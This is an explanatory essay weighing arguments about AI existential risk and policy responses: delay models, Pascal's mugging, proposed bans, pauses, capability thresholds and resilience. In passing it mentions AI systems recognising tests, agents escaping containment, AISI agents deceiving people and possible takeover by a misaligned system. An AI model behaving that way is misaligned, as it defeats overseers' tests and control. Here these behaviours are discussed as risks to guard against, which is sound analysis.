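The philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of emergency departments, which test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the amount of evidence people should demand depends on which mistake is worse.

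Price and Connelly also describe the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. AI has no comparable group of engineers who designed the system and agree about how it will fail.

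They suggest the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. That limit is hard to defend as a condition for going ahead. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 820 expected deaths among people now alive, while waiting a year to get the risk that low could lead to millions of deaths if AI would have prevented them. They make a better case with their main argument, which is that *Nature* was dismissing the danger, and anyone who does that needs strong evidence that the danger is very small.

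Michael Vermeer of RAND doesn't think precaution justifies a ban. He argues in Scientific American that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits, and that we shouldn't give these up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". This is a good objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay, which would only postpone the benefits. An uncertain risk also isn't necessarily small. Vermeer does support spending on safety research, partly because it would also reduce lesser harms from AI.

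### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Some critics think any argument from extinction is a trick with large numbers. They call it "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You think he is almost certainly lying. But however small you think the chance is that he's telling the truth, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Something has gone wrong if he can always get the wallet by raising his offer.

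The charge doesn't apply to a 5% risk of extinction. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely, and a 5% risk means 410 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is serious even without counting future generations. The charge would be fair against someone who gave AI a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction and relied on trillions of trillions of future people to make that matter.

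A 5% estimate can be wrong, and the calculation changes at the lowest estimates. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002%, or about 1,600 expected deaths. At that probability, delaying AI for a year would lead to more expected deaths than it avoided if AI would prevent even 1% of deaths.

### Do future generations change the answer?

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. People disagree about whether this is a loss in itself, but counting it usually makes waiting more attractive. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), humanity faces other dangers while it waits, so it is best to launch AGI once safety stops improving faster than those dangers accumulate.

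Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 22 years to launch it, when the risk from AI is about 1%. In Bostrom's model for people now alive, the best choice at the same 10% risk is to launch at once, or to wait a few years if the model uses the real death rate. Concern for future generations is therefore usually needed to justify waiting decades, but not to justify a short delay.

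Jones found an exception when AI brings medical benefits. Without them, the risk his planner accepts falls towards zero as the planner gives the future more weight. But if AI halves the death rate and the planner hardly discounts the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. That result compares launching AI with never having it, so it isn't an argument against launching it later, when it might be safer.

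### Waiting to learn

Extinction is permanent, whereas a society can usually reverse a decision to delay AI. Jones cites the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are partly irreversible. But delay also does irreversible harm, because people who die in the meantime can't benefit from AI later. Bostrom also warns that a temporary pause could harden into a permanent ban.

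The value of waiting also depends on what people can learn from it. In one of Bostrom's models, researchers test a system repeatedly, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its real risk. If the group that puts the risk at 0.1% and the group that puts it at 20% are equally likely to be right, one failed test would make it 99.5% likely that the pessimists were right. One pass would hardly change the odds, but ten in a row would cut the pessimists' chance of being right to about 10% and the combined risk estimate from 10% to 2%.

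If people launched a system only after it had passed ten tests, expected deaths from extinction would fall from about 820 million to about 90 million. They would have to weigh that reduction against the deaths during the delay and the lives lost by holding back systems that would have been safe. Real tests are also less informative than the ones assumed here, because a system may recognise that it is being tested.

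Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a very capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include a pause. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he also found cases in which some pause was best.

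Bostrom's advice assumes that developers can keep such a system contained while they study it, but OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents in July 2026. It also assumes that the people in charge would hold back a system that failed its tests. If they would launch it anyway, testing could still help engineers improve it but would no longer help anyone decide when to launch.

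## Which measures does the disagreement leave reasonable?

By December 2026, proposals in the United States ranged from a permanent ban on superintelligence to a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research. These proposals depend on different parts of the argument for existential risk, so someone who rejects one premise may still have good reason to support some of them. They also differ in what harm they would do if the argument is wrong and what harm they would fail to prevent if it is right.

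### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty to stop the development of more capable AI, with military strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort. Near-certainty of extinction might justify that. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has to compare it with the risk that bombing another country's data centre would start a nuclear war.

In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national law instead. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process.

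The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would reach that total in under 12 days. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy one that was not already public.

The permanent ban is justified only if superintelligence is possible and nobody should build it, however much safety research improves. If superintelligence is impossible, people lose very little by forbidding it. They lose the most if they could have built it safely, because they would go without its benefits for as long as the law lasted. The pause can be justified by the weaker premise that safeguards are falling behind, but the losses would start at once.

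The definition also affects how many useful systems a ban would forbid. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include AGI. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a narrower ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. If the critics are right, the broader wording would forbid many useful and harmless systems.

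If the argument is right, the law could still miss dangerous systems, because training keeps getting more efficient. The 700-fold gain since 2019 is about 2.5-fold a year, so the regulator would have to cut the threshold by about 60% at each annual adjustment to keep covering equally capable systems. Unless the regulator made an exception, the rule against modifying models might also stop developers from retraining a model to correct dangerous behaviour, which is some of the work the pause was meant to make time for.

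An American law would not bind other countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A longer pause could therefore give up the American lead. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy, but China would also have to agree.

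Whether China would stop depends partly on whether its leaders think people can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, a Chinese one is no better for China than an American one, and both governments have reason to stop. But the first country to build one that people can control would gain enormous power, which gives both governments reason to hurry.

The bill may be more popular with voters than in Congress. Common Dreams reports a September poll of more than 1,300 likely voters in which 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% supported it. But respondents gave one answer about the pause and the permanent ban together, so we can't tell which they wanted. Both versions of the bill were still in committee when Sanders called AI a national emergency in a December speech. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*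 reports that he plans to revive the proposal when the new Congress convenes in January.

### Slowing down together

In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a coordinated slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the idea in September and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

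The plan works only if developers can use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show how a dangerous agent might behave. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If alignment takes decades, a year or two won't be enough. If the danger is imaginary, people still get the benefits of AI, but a year or two late.

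In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again described halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Even if this delayed all of AI's benefits by six weeks, and AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would more than make up for the roughly 700,000 lives lost.

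His most specific proposal would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. If each generation of models takes six months and needs help from the one before, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 50%, and a 14-day wait by about 8%. If AI cut the work to a week, a 90-day wait would still limit a company to about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow about 17.

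A long wait slows progress most if an intelligence explosion is under way, and less if self-improvement turns out to be slow. A company might avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none of which counted as significant.

The rest of the plan needs rivals to cooperate. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult for companies and would need government support. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk's endorsement, "Dario is right", didn't commit him to any policy. Even a large slowdown might not look like one, because progress is so fast. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as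 a year earlier. Halving that pace would only return it to its 2025 level.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

A company can also promise to stop if a model reaches a certain level of ability before adequate safeguards are ready. People who disagree about whether dangerous abilities are coming can all accept this promise, because it applies only if those abilities appear. If they never appear, the company has paid for some testing, and if they appear but turn out to be harmless, it has also delayed a product.

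The promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. It has since voluntarily delayed a model by six weeks, which is to its credit, but that is much easier than an open-ended delay while a competitor overtakes it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose thresholds that limit how far superintelligence may surpass people in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November. The thresholds could rise as safeguards improve, and OpenAI wants competitors to share them. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

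This proposal doesn't depend on AI systems having goals that conflict with people's. OpenAI argues that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. Someone who trusts alignment research but worries about gradual disempowerment could therefore support the proposal.

Deciding what to measure is harder. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the inverse of their geometric mean. A model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. Developers can calculate perplexity easily, and the model can't refuse or argue as it might in a behavioural test.

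But perplexity is a poor measure of what a model can do with its predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

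### Preparing for failure

Narayanan and Kapoor favor improving society's resilience, meaning its ability to limit damage and recover from it, over restricting who may build powerful AI. They doubt restrictions can last, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. They also think relying on a few approved developers makes everyone vulnerable to the same mistakes.

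Their approach puts many defences outside the model. A criminal can ask for a friendly email to a colleague without mentioning that it is part of a fraud, so a model can't reliably refuse such requests. An email filter can still catch the message, whichever model wrote it. Better security for power grids and hospitals would help against human attackers even if no AI system ever sought power.

Building resilience therefore sacrifices little if the argument for existential risk is wrong. If the argument is right, resilience helps only while people can still recover, so relying on it assumes that Ngo's fourth premise is false, or at least that the first serious failures will leave people in charge. Even so, well-defended computer systems would make a takeover less likely to succeed, which gives a misaligned system less reason to attempt one.

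The two approaches conflict most over models that anyone can download. Supporters of resilience can welcome these because they spread power and let more people find faults. But nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Who would hold the power to stop AI?

Strong restrictions give a lot of power to whoever enforces them. The department that Sanders and Casar propose could refuse companies permission to operate and order AI systems disconnected or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). Some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. A government might use these powers to protect the public, but it might also use them to punish a company it disliked or reward one that had helped it.

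Licensing is more dangerous in this respect than a ban on everyone, because it leaves a few licensed companies, or the government, with systems that nobody else may build. Critics of Amodei's plan worry that established companies would gain influence over the standards and face less competition. Leaving the industry alone doesn't solve the problem either. Common Dreams reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former senior researcher at Google DeepMind, turned down jobs at other AI companies because of the power they were already accumulating. A regulator would be safer if courts could overturn its decisions and its emergency powers expired unless lawmakers renewed them.

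### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Some critics would object to all this attention to superintelligence even if the measures were well designed. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for self-regulation;
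- it helps companies turn the discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to make laws about future systems.

If it does these things, the argument goes, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

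The most direct evidence they cite is a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as existential risk got more attention. Organisations working on AI ethics also continued to receive funding. This counts against any large shift of attention or money away from present harms, but it can't rule out that interest in them would have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

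Some competition for money and staff is inevitable. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased material from training data, which helps with discrimination but may do nothing about a system that seeks power. Other measures serve both purposes. For example, an inspector with access to a company's records could look for both discrimination and unauthorised hacking. The objection is about how people divide their effort, and the risk could be real even if it received too much attention.

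### Is the real problem human weakness?

Another objection, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, is that AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat, and people have other good reasons to reduce them. On this view, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

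The first part is close to Amodei's view that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and societies make. The conclusion doesn't follow, because people may have to study dangerous AI to find out which failings matter. AISI made a human mistake when it failed to forbid its agents to deceive people, but general advice to be careful would not have revealed it.

Defenders of the objection can reply that every AI disaster will involve some human failing if we trace it back far enough. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this makes the claim true but no help in deciding what to do. They add that people may be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough, and may get only one chance with a superintelligence. Good regulation of ordinary carelessness is still worthwhile, and would probably prevent many of the accidents that superforecasters expect.

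### Where agreement ends

Independent testing, incident reporting and better security are reasonable on almost any view of the risk. Tests can reveal whether a model helps criminals and whether it resists control. Incident reports let other companies correct a fault before they repeat it, and they would give sceptics and pessimists the same evidence. Better security makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for the model to escape. Even Anthropic, which emphasises safety, says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable.

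People who agree on little else already support these measures. In September, ten House members from both parties asked for faster action on AI oversight bills. President Trump, who opposes heavy regulation, signed an order in June that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release. Amodei welcomes the hotline that the White House has arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting as part of resilience.

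The agreement does not extend to what should happen when a model does badly on a test. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants authorities to be able to block the model, and wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. A Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release. OpenAI would let developers continue once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough, while Sanders would never let anyone build a superintelligence.

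Much of the disagreement depends on whether people could recover from a serious failure. Someone who thinks they could can wait for clear evidence of harm before giving an agency the power to stop a model, but anyone who expects no second chance wants the agency to have that power, and the staff to use it, before the first dangerous model is ready.
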